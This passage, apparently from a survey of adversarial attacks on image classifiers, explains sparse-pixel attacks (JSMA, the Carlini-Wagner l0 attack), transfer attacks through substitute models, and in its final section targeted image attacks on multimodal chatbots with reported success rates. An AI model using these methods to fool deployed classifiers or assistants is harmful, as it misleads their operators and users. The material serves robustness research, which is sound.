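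The same puzzle shows that a target can make the problem harder. In a linear classifier with many classes, each road can stand for a rival class that leads the target by 1, and each junction for a pixel. Changing a pixel removes the lead of every rival whose road meets at that junction. A targeted attack has to overtake all the rivals, so finding the fewest pixels to change means solving vertex cover. An untargeted attack needs only one wrong class to overtake the original, so the attacker can apply the greedy rule to each wrong class in turn.

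NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular images can be much easier. Deng and colleagues prove bounds that cover many pixel sets at once, so they don't have to check most sets individually. On fully connected networks, they proved for 87.2% of their candidate cases that no change to five pixels could alter the label, taking 75 seconds on average. However, these networks classified small images.

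### The l1 distance as a stand-in

The usual way around the difficulty is to minimise the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, which is convex and tends to produce sparse solutions. Reducing any change by 0.1 lowers the l1 distance by 0.1, however small the change already is, so minimising the distance tends to push small changes all the way to zero. Under squared l2, the same reduction lowers the distance by less as the change shrinks, so many pixels keep small changes.

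In the four-pixel example, the solution with the smallest l1 distance puts as much of the change as possible into the pixel with the strongest effect. If pixels could take any value, the attacker would change the first pixel by 2.0 and leave the rest alone. But a valid pixel can't change by more than 1. After clipping, the margin drops by only 0.5 and the attack fails. Modas and colleagues found the same problem on a VGG-16 network. An l1 attack that ignored the valid range fooled the network on almost 100% of images by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but after clipping, the fooling rate fell to 13%.

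If the attack respects the range from the start, minimizing l1 selects the right pixels in this example, changing the first two by 1 and the third by 0.67. In other cases, the range means that minimizing l1 does not minimize l0. Suppose the margin must fall by 0.5, and five pixels each lower it by 1.0 per unit of brightness but are so close to white that they can rise by only 0.1. A sixth pixel lowers it by 0.5 per unit and can rise by 1.0. Changing the five pixels gives an l1 distance of 0.5, while changing the sixth alone gives 1.0, so minimizing l1 changes five pixels when one would be enough. *Mind the box* (2021) proves a related result about single steps: the steepest descent direction under l1 becomes less sparse once it takes the valid range into account.

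Croce and Hein accordingly classify SparseFool as an l1 attack. In their tests on CIFAR-10, it changed a median of 12 pixels, while their own search, which counts pixels directly, changed a median of 2. Part of that gap comes from SparseFool's linear approximation of the classifier rather than from l1. Modas and colleagues acknowledge that the method's solutions are often suboptimal and accept this in exchange for speed.

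### Does a low count mean a small change?

The case for l0 as a measure of similarity depends on three steps.

1. If few pixels differ, almost all of the image is intact.
2. A person looking at an image that is almost all intact won't notice the change, or will at least still see the same thing.
3. A classifier that changes its answer has therefore made a mistake.

The first step is true by definition, but the second makes two claims. The first of these is false, because a single bright dot on a plain blue sky has an l0 distance of 1, the lowest possible for any change, yet anyone can see it. Croce and Hein point out that people easily spot almost any variation in an area of uniform colour, and an l0 attack can give a pixel a completely different colour from its neighbours. In one of their examples, the attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels, yet the changes are clearly visible.

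Changing one pixel by one grey level also gives a distance of 1, although nobody could see the difference. Changing every pixel this way gives the maximum distance, and the change can still be invisible. Carlini and Wagner could give ImageNet photographs any label they wanted by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. A low count is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to go unnoticed, a point that *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes about p-norms in general. In a behavioural experiment, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that none of the pixel norms it tested matched people's judgements of when two images look just noticeably different.

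Modas and colleagues view l0 more favourably. They describe their sparsest changes as either imperceptible or easy to ignore, and say the noise becomes more visible as more pixels change. Changes that are easy to ignore may still be visible, though, and making each one fainter requires changing more pixels. In one of their examples, the attack altered 0.227% of the pixels when it could use the full brightness range, 1.058% when each value could move by at most 30 levels, and 4.296% when the limit was 10.

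The claim that people still see the same thing holds up better, though it depends on the image. A sticker of 20 × 20 pixels covers 0.8% of a 224 × 224 photograph, and a person who notices it on a refrigerator can still recognize the refrigerator. On a 28 × 28 digit, however, a short stroke across the open top of a 4 can turn it into a 9, so a classifier that labels the altered image "9" is correct.

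Croce and Hein see an l0 attack as a test of how a model copes with failed pixels or large local changes, such as a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. This fits the definition of l0 much better than requiring the change to be invisible, because a dead pixel can take any value and dirt can hide whatever is behind it. But an l0 attack is far worse than ordinary damage, since the attacker chooses both the pixels and their colours. When Modas and colleagues set randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, matching the typical number that SparseFool had changed, they fooled four ImageNet networks on only 9.6% to 18.2% of images. SparseFool fooled the networks on every image. In size, though, a small l0 budget is too lenient a test, because fifty pixels would cover barely more than a 7 × 7 patch, much less than the sticker.

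Carlini and Wagner declined to say which metric is best and left the design of a better one to future work. They used l0, l2 and l-infinity because earlier attacks and defences had done so. Declining to choose is reasonable if the metrics represent different threats. For example, someone worried about dirt on a camera lens learns little from a network's resistance to faint noise over the whole image.

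## Choosing which pixels to change: growing a set or shrinking one

No attacker can test every set of pixels, so a few-pixel attack needs a rule for choosing which ones to change. In 2015 Papernot and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which starts with no changed pixels and adds two at a time. The l0 attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 instead starts by allowing every pixel to change, then rules pixels out until ruling out more would make it fail. Both attacks are targeted and need white-box access.

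### How JSMA scores pixels

The Jacobian of a network is a table with one row per pixel and one column per class, so it has 784 × 10 entries for an MNIST digit. Each entry is the rate at which that class's output changes as that pixel gets brighter. The gradient of a loss has only one number per pixel. Separate entries for each class let the attacker see whether brightening a pixel raises the target class's output, lowers the other classes' outputs, or does both.

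JSMA boils the ten numbers for each pixel down to two. The first, aᵢ, is the rate at which pixel i raises the target's logit. The second, bᵢ, is the rate at which it raises all the other logits added together:

aᵢ = ∂Z(x)ₜ / ∂xᵢ

bᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Z(x)ⱼ / ∂xᵢ

The saliency score is then

S(x, t)ᵢ = aᵢ × |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise

A pixel therefore gets a nonzero score only if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels meet both conditions, so they score pairs, adding the two pixels' rates before applying the conditions. Here are the scores for three invented pixels.

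| Pixels | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| A and C | 0.3 | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.35 |

Pixel B helps the target most but slightly raises its rivals, and pixel C lowers the rivals but also slightly lowers the target. Each scores zero alone, but they make the best pair because each offsets the other's flaw. Larger groups would allow more offsetting, but the number of groups to check grows quickly. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels and 80 million triples.

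The two conditions would be equivalent if a and b came from the softmax scores, because those scores add up to 1 and b would always equal −a. Papernot and colleagues use the logits because softmax produces extreme derivatives, and they report better results that way. Logits have no fixed sum, so changing a pixel can raise the logits of the target and other classes together.

### The steps of the attack

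1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Score every pair of available pixels and choose the best pair.
3. Add a fixed amount θ to the brightness of both.
4. Remove from the search any pixel that has become fully black or white.
5. Stop if the network now gives the target label, if no pixels are left, or if the number of changed pixels has reached a limit Υ. Otherwise start again from step 1.

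Papernot and colleagues set θ, the change to each chosen pixel, to +1, which turns the pixel white. With smaller or negative values, the attack had to change more pixels. Once a pixel is white, the attack never considers it again, and they call this a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". They set Υ, the limit on changed pixels, to 14.5% of the image because a higher limit hardly raised the success rate. Since the attack changes two pixels per round, this limit allows 56 rounds, or 112 pixels.

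### JSMA on handwritten digits

The test network was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of the MNIST training, validation and test sets and attacked each image once for each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 270,000 attacks. JSMA succeeded in 97.10% of them. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32, and each took less than a second. A version that darkens pixels succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attacks. They suggest that darkening removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. Most of an MNIST image is also already black, which leaves few pixels to darken.

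Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, and 1 and 7 were very hard. The restriction to brightening would explain much of this pattern, because an attacker can add strokes to a 1 to make an 8 but can't erase parts of an 8 to make a 1. Papernot and colleagues, who tracked the class probabilities during the attacks, explain it differently. They found that the hard source-target pairs needed more pixels to leave the original class, while the remaining distance to the target was similar for all pairs. They connect this with the network's greater confidence in some digits.

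They measured the difficulty of each pair of digits by running the attack with nine limits from 0.3% to 38.3% and averaging the share of changed pixels over the success rates. They also proposed predicting this difficulty without an attack by counting how many pairs of pixels in the original image have a positive score. A target with few such pairs should be hard to reach. The predicted and measured grids look alike, though the paper gives no correlation between them.

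The success rate also depends on the network. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-Based Saliency Maps Attacks*, trained two LeNet-type networks. On the one with 98.9% test accuracy, JSMA reached its target 96.7% of the time, close to the original result. On the one with 99.5% accuracy, it succeeded only 87.3% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average.

### What people saw

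Papernot and colleagues also showed digits to 349 people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. Participants named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They named 90% correctly when up to 14.29% of the pixels were changed (112 pixels, the attack's limit), and 71% when more were changed. When θ was between −0.7 and +0.7, they did about as well as on the unaltered digits.

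The study measured whether people still read the same digit after the changes. They mostly did, although the error rate roughly doubled, from 4.7% to 10%, so the network's new answer may not have been a clear mistake for some of the altered images. The paper concludes that humans cannot perceive the changes, but the participants never had to say whether an image looked altered, and white specks on a black background are easy to see.

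### The Carlini-Wagner l0 attack

Carlini and Wagner used their l2 attack, which spreads small changes over many pixels, as a tool for finding out which pixels matter.

1. Allow every pixel to change and run the l2 attack. The result is an adversarial image x + δ.
2. Compute the gradient g of the margin at that image and multiply it by the change, pixel by pixel. The product gᵢδᵢ estimates how much pixel i contributed.
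3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least, which returns it to its original value for the rest of the attack.
4. Run the l2 attack again on the pixels that can still change, starting from the previous solution.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the l2 attack fails, then return the last image that worked.

The gradient matters in step 2 because a large change to a pixel contributes nothing if the network's output doesn't depend on that pixel. When Carlini and Wagner ranked the pixels by the size of the change alone, the final images had 1.5 times as many changed pixels. Starting from the previous solution saves a lot of time because freezing one more pixel usually changes the best solution only slightly. In each round, the attack starts with a very small weight c on the loss and doubles it until the l2 attack succeeds or c exceeds a fixed limit.

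In the four-pixel example from the previous section, the margin must fall by 1.0, and the pixels can lower it by at most 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Round | Pixels allowed | Changes | Contributions | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 0.79, 0.79, 0.26 | 0.50, 0.24, 0.24, 0.03 | Freeze pixel 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | Tie; freeze pixel 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.30 | The margin falls by only 0.8, so the l2 attack fails |

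The attack returns the image from round 2. It has three changed pixels, which is the minimum here.

### The printed rule and the released code

The paper's formula has the wrong sign. It freezes the pixel with the lowest gᵢδᵢ, but the product for a helpful change is negative because the change lowers the margin. In round 1 the products are −0.50 for pixel 1 and −0.03 for pixel 4, so an attacker who followed the formula would freeze pixel 1, the most useful one. Carlini's program *l0_attack.py* (2016) multiplies absolute values and freezes the pixel with the smallest result, which matches the paper's explanation in words.

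The program also differs from the paper in taking the gradient of the whole objective, including the distance term, at an image already classified as the target. The margin term has a cut-off, so it is normally zero and flat for such an image, and only the distance term has a gradient. Each pixel's score then depends on how much the pixel has changed and how close it is to black or white, but no longer directly on the classifier. This is close to the simpler ranking that Carlini and Wagner found to be worse, so their published results may come from a different version of the program.

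The paper also describes freezing one pixel per round, whereas Carlini's program can freeze several. It starts with the lowest-scoring pixel and works upwards, stopping once it has frozen at least 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels, or as soon as it has frozen one with a score above 0.01. It can freeze up to nine pixels in a round if all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have changed, up to three if 100 have changed, and only one if fewer than 12 have. Freezing in batches saves time, but if the l2 attack fails after a batch of two, the program stops without checking whether it could have frozen just one of them.

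### How many pixels each attack needs

Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with two versions of JSMA, with no limit on the number of changes. One version used the logits, as in the original JSMA paper, and the other used the softmax scores, as Papernot and colleagues did in later work. The comparison covered the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the mean number of changed pixels.

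| Images and target | Carlini-Wagner l0 | JSMA, logits | JSMA, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, random | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 | 150 | 240 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 48 | not run | not run |
| ImageNet, random | 410 | not run | not run |
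| ImageNet, least likely | 5,200 | not run | not run |

Every attack that ran succeeded on every image, except that JSMA with logits reached 98% for the hardest MNIST targets. For a random target, JSMA changed about three times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, and four to eight times as many on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gap could be smaller, because Carlini and Wagner's table gives only one figure per attack and may count channel values rather than pixels. If so, JSMA's figure of 58 could mean as few as 20 changed pixels.

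The results in the table also don't settle whether JSMA should use logits, since the softmax version was better on MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) found that the softmax version needed fewer pixels on all three of their image datasets, contrary to the original advice.

JSMA has no ImageNet results because of the pair search. An image for Inception-v3 contains 268,203 numbers, so scoring every pair would take about 70 billion calculations at each step. Carlini and Wagner say that success "falls off dramatically" without the pair search, and they recorded JSMA as failing on every image. The 0% in their table therefore reflects the amount of computation required, and that reasoning holds only for the logit version. With softmax scores, b equals −a, so a pair's score is the square of its combined a, and the best pair is always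 the two pixels with the highest a. Finding them takes a single pass through the list, so the softmax version could have run on ImageNet, whether or not it would have succeeded.

### Pixel counts as shares of the image

For a random target label, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 2.0% of the pixels in an MNIST image, 1.3% in a CIFAR-10 image and 0.46% in an ImageNet image. An attacker with white-box access can therefore choose the label of a large photograph by changing about 410 pixels. Together, these would cover about the same area as the 20 × 20 sticker from the previous section, but the attacker can scatter them anywhere in the image.

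The same number of pixels is a smaller share of a larger image, so the falling shares don't show that the ImageNet network is the least robust of the three. From MNIST to ImageNet, the number of changed pixels rose about 26-fold while the total rose 114-fold. The networks also differ in their training and number of labels, and Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing results between models directly.

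The robustness ranking also depends on the target label. Reaching the least likely label on ImageNet required changing 5.8% of the pixels, compared with 4.2% for the hardest labels on MNIST and 2.3% for those on CIFAR-10. By that measure, the ImageNet network looks the most robust.

### What each method can miss

An attack that grows its set of pixels can't undo an early choice. Croce and Hein give this as a reason to avoid step-by-step selection, since a poor pixel chosen at the start affects everything that follows. JSMA also adds pixels in pairs, so it changes four when three would be enough.

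Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, measured how many unnecessary pixels greedy growth adds. Their untargeted attack first adds pixels until the label changes, then tries to drop them, starting with those it changed least. On ImageNet, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 10 brightness levels, growth alone used 537 pixels on average. The dropping step reduced this to 427, so about a fifth had been unnecessary.

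An attack that shrinks its set can go wrong in the opposite way, by freezing a pixel it should have kept. In the six-pixel example from the previous section, changing the sixth pixel alone can lower the margin far enough. Without it, the other five, which are nearly white, must all change. The l2 attack tends to make many small changes, so it moves the first five by 0.095 each and the sixth by 0.048. The attack then freezes the sixth because it contributes the least. The other five are just enough together, so the attack returns five changed pixels instead of one.

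The l2 attack's weakness here is that it doesn't take into account how many pixels it changes. *AutoAdversary* (2022) makes this criticism of JSMA, the Carlini-Wagner attack and several later methods, all of which choose the pixels in one step and work out the changes in another.

Carlini and Wagner claim only that their final set contains no unnecessary pixel, not that it is the smallest, but even this isn't guaranteed. In the previous section's example with two rival classes, pixel 1 reduces both leads by just over half, and pixels 2 and 3 each remove one of them. The l2 attack moves pixel 1 by 0.70 and the other two by 0.58 each, so pixel 2 or pixel 3 gets the lowest score. Once either is frozen, the attack can no longer overtake both rivals. It stops at this first failure and returns all three pixels, even though pixel 1 is unnecessary. Dong and colleagues avoid this in their dropping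 stage by marking a pixel as necessary when its removal fails and then trying the next.

Tests on real networks confirm that both early attacks miss much smaller sets of pixels. Croce and Hein ran them on the same networks as their own search, which tests single-pixel changes first and then samples combinations of the best ones. To change the label of a CIFAR-10 image, JSMA needed 54.5 pixels on average, the Carlini-Wagner attack 16.6 and Croce and Hein's search 2.8. On MNIST the averages were 83.9, 46.0 and 9.2, although the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 87.9% of the images. Carlini and Wagner had reported much better results for the easiest target, with 8.5 pixels and 100% success. Croce and Hein used a different network and the CleverHans software library's version of the attack, and either could explain the difference.

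### Later versions of JSMA

JSMA had other restrictions, so the comparison with the Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't prove that growing a set is a bad idea. The version tested could only turn pixels fully white, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack can lighten or darken a pixel by any amount and readjusts every change in each round. Later attacks still grew a set but removed some of the other restrictions.

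One weakness of JSMA is that b weights all the rival classes equally. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, JSMA won't brighten it, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. The margin loss doesn't have this problem because it uses only the strongest rival's logit.

Combey and colleagues fixed this by multiplying each rival's rate by its softmax score, so that classes with a probability near zero hardly count. They derive the weights from the logarithm of the target's score, which changes with pixel i at the rate

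(1 − F(x)ₜ) ∂Z(x)ₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ≠ₜ F(x)ₖ ∂Z(x)ₖ/∂xᵢ

They replace b with the sum on the right and call the result Weighted JSMA. Another version, Taylor JSMA, also multiplies a pixel's rates by how much brighter the pixel can still get. In the six-pixel example above, ordinary JSMA would start with the nearly white pixels, because they have the strongest effect per unit. Taylor JSMA would give the sixth pixel the highest individual score, because it can brighten ten times as much.

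Combey and colleagues tested all three versions on correctly classified test images, with a limit of 112 changes.

| Test | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success | 87.3% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, mean changes | 44.6 | 38.1 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10, success | 84.9% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, mean changes | 46.1 | 38.8 | 37.5 |

The means cover only successful attacks, and the new versions also succeed on harder cases where JSMA fails, so the means probably understate the improvement. Taylor JSMA took 29% less time than JSMA when the attacks ran one by one, because it needed fewer rounds. With 1,000 attacks running together, the difference disappeared, because the batch ran until its slowest attack finished.

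On the first 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, the Carlini-Wagner attack still needed fewer changes, 25 on average, and succeeded 99.9% of the time. But it took about an hour and a half per image to reach all nine targets, compared with 100 seconds for the new versions. Carlini and Wagner had reported a much smaller gap, with their attack 2 to 10 times slower than their own optimised version of JSMA.

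To speed up the pair search, Norton and Qi (2017), in *Adversarial-Playground*, rank the pixels by their effect on the target and consider only pairs that include at least one of the top k. On MNIST, with k at 15% of the pixels and at most 15% of the image changed, this cut the time per attack from 0.75 to 0.47 seconds, while the success rate fell from 82.4% to 81.6%. With k at 30%, the success rate rose to 84.4%, higher than for the full search. Skipping pairs can only improve the result if the highest-scoring pair is often not the best choice, so the score is at most a rough guide. Norton and Qi describe k as a small constant, but in their tests it is a percentage of the pixels. The work therefore still grows with the square of the image size, and on ImageNet 15% of 70 billion calculations would remain.

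Wiyatno and Xu's Maximal JSMA considers every class at each step and chooses the target and whether to brighten or darken pixels, rather than fixing these in advance. It stops at any wrong label. On an undefended MNIST network, the logit version needed 15.3 pixels on average, compared with 52.0 for ordinary JSMA aimed at its easiest target. With softmax scores, the average fell only from 17.9 to 14.1, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 15.5 to 19.1. The attack is still greedy, so more freedom at each step doesn't guarantee a smaller final set of pixels.

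Growing and shrinking performed most similarly in an untargeted test by Combey and colleagues on 1,000 traffic-sign images. Their growing attack, which combined the maximal approach with their own weights, changed 15.5 values on average with 99.4% success. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which shrinks the set, changed 13.6 with 97.8% success and took 41 times as long. Most of JSMA's original disadvantage in this setting therefore came from its score and its fixed direction rather than from growing the set. The evidence is weaker for targeted attacks, because the Carlini-Wagner attack still did clearly better on CIFAR-10.

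None of these versions solves the problem of large images, and Combey and colleagues recommend theirs only for small ones. JSMA is still used when the input is small enough for a pair search. For example, *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) applies it to models that detect unusual behaviour in industrial equipment.

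## Targeted attacks through substitute models

The first black-box attacks on neural networks were transfer attacks. The attacker uses gradients from a substitute (many papers call it a "surrogate"), a model whose weights they have, to alter an image, and then submits the image to the victim, the model they want to fool. If the victim also misclassifies the image, the attack has transferred. This often works because two models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes, so an image that crosses a boundary in one has a fair chance of crossing the corresponding boundary in the other.

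### Training a substitute on the victim's answers

An attacker who already has a model for the same task can use it as the substitute immediately. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) considers an attacker who has neither such a model nor a large set of labelled images, and who sees only the labels the victim model outputs. This attacker builds a substitute in five steps.

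1. Collect a few suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Choose a network architecture that suits the task.
3. Submit the images to the victim and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
5. Make a new image from each existing one, add the new images to the set and go back to step 3.

The rule for step 5 is

x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F(x)_c / ∂x)

where F is the substitute's output, c is the label the victim gave x, and λ is the size of the shift, usually 0.1. Every pixel moves by λ in whichever direction raises the substitute's output for class c. The new images therefore lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, which is where it most needs the victim's labels. When Papernot and colleagues submitted random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

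They tested the method on MetaMind, a service that trained a classifier on uploaded images and returned only labels. Its digit classifier was 94.97% accurate. They started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times, to 6,400 images. The resulting substitute classified only 67.00% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Even so, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples they made from the substitute, using the fast gradient sign method with a shift of 0.3. Starting with 150 MNIST test images instead raised this rate to 84.24%. A substitute can therefore be useful without being very accurate, as long as its decision boundaries are close to the victim's.

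With only 800 queries, they also misled digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services, on 96.19% and 88.94% of the images respectively. These rates include the about 8% of images that the two classifiers got wrong without any attack.

All of these attacks were untargeted, and the attacker had little control over which wrong label the classifier gave. As the perturbation grew, MetaMind's classifier labelled most of the images 4 or 8. ZOO, a later attack that uses confidence scores, took substitute training as its baseline.

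### Why a chosen label transfers badly

Suppose an attacker wants the victim model to label a photograph of a pug "sea lion". On the adversarial image, the substitute's logits are 6 for sea lion, 5 for otter and 4 for pug, while the victim's are 5, 6 and 4. Neither model labels the image "pug", so the attack transfers as an untargeted attack, but it fails as a targeted one because the victim labels the image "otter".

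*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared how well untargeted and targeted examples transfer between five ImageNet networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet). It used 100 images that all five classified correctly, with target labels far in meaning from the true ones. With one network as the substitute, between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples misled each of the others. The substitute always gave the targeted examples their target label, but no other network did so for more than 4% of them. Larger changes to the image didn't help. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports a similar result from a team in a 2017 contest, whose targeted examples from a single model lowered other models' accuracy but almost never produced the target label.

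Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish by varying amounts in two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, and recorded each network's label for every combination. The regions where the networks labelled the fish correctly had closely matching edges, so an image that left one region usually left the others too. Just past the edge in the gradient direction, all three ResNets gave the label "orange". Further out, the labels differed between networks, even among the ResNets. No network produced more than 21 of its 1,000 labels on this plane, so an attack confined to it couldn't reach most target labels.

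They also found that different networks' gradients were almost perpendicular, so a small step that raises the target class's logit on one network may barely change it on another.

### One image against several models

If an image gets the target label from several different networks, it is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Liu and colleagues therefore optimised each image against k substitutes at once:

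minimise −log( (Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x*)) · 1ₜ ) + λ·d(x, x*)

Here x is the original image, x* is the adversarial one, and the sum runs over the substitutes from 1 to k. Jᵢ(x*) is the list of softmax scores that substitute i gives x*, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The list 1ₜ has a 1 in the target's place and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying by it picks out the target's average score. The first term is the cross-entropy of the averaged scores. In the second term, d is the distance between the images and λ sets its weight. This λ is unrelated to the one for the shift in substitute training.

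Liu and colleagues set λ to 0 in their experiments, which removes the distance term. They found that Adam, starting from the original image, still settled on an adversarial example near it. But the targeted images differed from the originals by a root-mean-square of about 30 brightness levels out of 255, while Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed less than half a level by the same measure for a random ImageNet target.

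Each of the five networks was the victim once, with the other four as equally weighted substitutes. The single-substitute columns show the best result from any one of those four.

| Victim | Any wrong label, one substitute | Any wrong label, four | Target label, one substitute | Target label, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
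| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

Using four substitute models made targeted transfer possible, but the attacks worked much better on the ResNets than on VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. When the target was a ResNet, two of the four substitutes were also ResNets.

The attack didn't always succeed on the substitutes either. They gave the target label to between 63% and 99% of the images. The objective depends only on the average target score, so scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 count the same as four scores of 0.25. The team in the 2017 contest concentrated on the classifiers that were harder to fool, and came third in the targeted track.

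Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they didn't know. Most of the adversarial images misled it. The service returned labels close in meaning to the target for 18% of the targeted images made with four substitutes and 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone. For example, it returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple" for a picture of rosehips whose target was "stupa", a Buddhist shrine. The researchers judged closeness themselves, so these rates are approximate.

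### Why cross-entropy fades and what a logit loss changes

Targeted examples need many more optimisation steps than untargeted ones to transfer well. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) reports that most earlier tests had stopped after 20 steps or fewer, and so had underestimated what simple attacks could do.

Longer runs expose a weakness in cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to the target's logit, the target's score minus 1, shrinks as the attack succeeds. At a score of 0.99 it is −0.01, and at 0.9999 it is −0.0001. By then the attack has succeeded on the substitute but may still be far from the victim's boundary. Zhao, Liu and Larson replaced cross-entropy with the target's logit, with its sign reversed:

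loss = −Z(x′)ₜ

The gradient of this loss with respect to the target's logit is always −1, so the attack keeps pushing towards the target class no matter how high its score already is.

The table gives targeted success on 1,000 images with ResNet-50 as the only substitute. No pixel value could change by more than 16 levels.

| Victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
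|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 29.3% | 42.6% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.3% | 24.0% | 30.4% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The attacks also used three existing techniques: momentum, smoothing the gradient, and randomly resizing and padding the image before each step. Random resizing made by far the biggest difference, probably because it keeps the attack from relying on details that affect only the substitute model.

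The shrinking gradient may not fully explain these results, because the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the gradient's size should hardly matter. The two losses also push in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the target's logit relative to those of the strongest remaining rival classes on the substitute, which may not be the strongest on the victim, while the logit loss only raises the target's logit. In keeping with this, Zhao, Liu and Larson found that the Carlini-Wagner loss, which also involves a rival class, did consistently worse than the logit loss.

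The logit loss's advantage over cross-entropy depends on the target class. When the target was the class the network already ranked second, cross-entropy succeeded more often (89.9% versus 83.8%). For the lowest-ranked class, the logit loss did better (52.8% versus 25.1%).

On Google's commercial image-labelling service, attacks using the logit loss with four substitutes succeeded on 18 of 100 images, compared with 7 for cross-entropy. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) later reported success on 342 of 500 images with ResNet-50 as the only substitute. In both tests, an attack succeeded if the target, or a label with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere in the list of up to ten labels, which is easier than making it the top label.

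### Image-and-text models

Much recent work on targeted transfer is about chatbots that accept images. These chatbots don't have a fixed list of classes, so the attacker chooses a target image and tries to make the chatbot describe the altered photograph as if it were that image. The substitutes are encoders, networks that turn images into lists of numbers so that images with similar content get similar lists. The usual choice is CLIP, a family of freely available encoders trained to match pictures with captions.

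*Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes the problem as optimising one image against a set of such encoders, with a limit ε on the change to any pixel value. A simple objective is

maximise (1/k) Σᵢ cos( Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(xₜ) )

where Eᵢ is the i-th encoder, xₜ is the target image, and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This is close to Liu and colleagues' formulation, with similarity to a target image in place of the target's score.

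*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which compares a random crop of the altered image with a random crop of the target at each step. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that M-Attack's gradients were almost perpendicular from one step to the next, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over ten crops per step and adds two images that resemble the target. Its substitute models are four CLIP encoders that divide the image into patches of different sizes.

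They tested both versions on 100 pairs of images, with a limit of 16 levels and 300 steps.

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, all keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |

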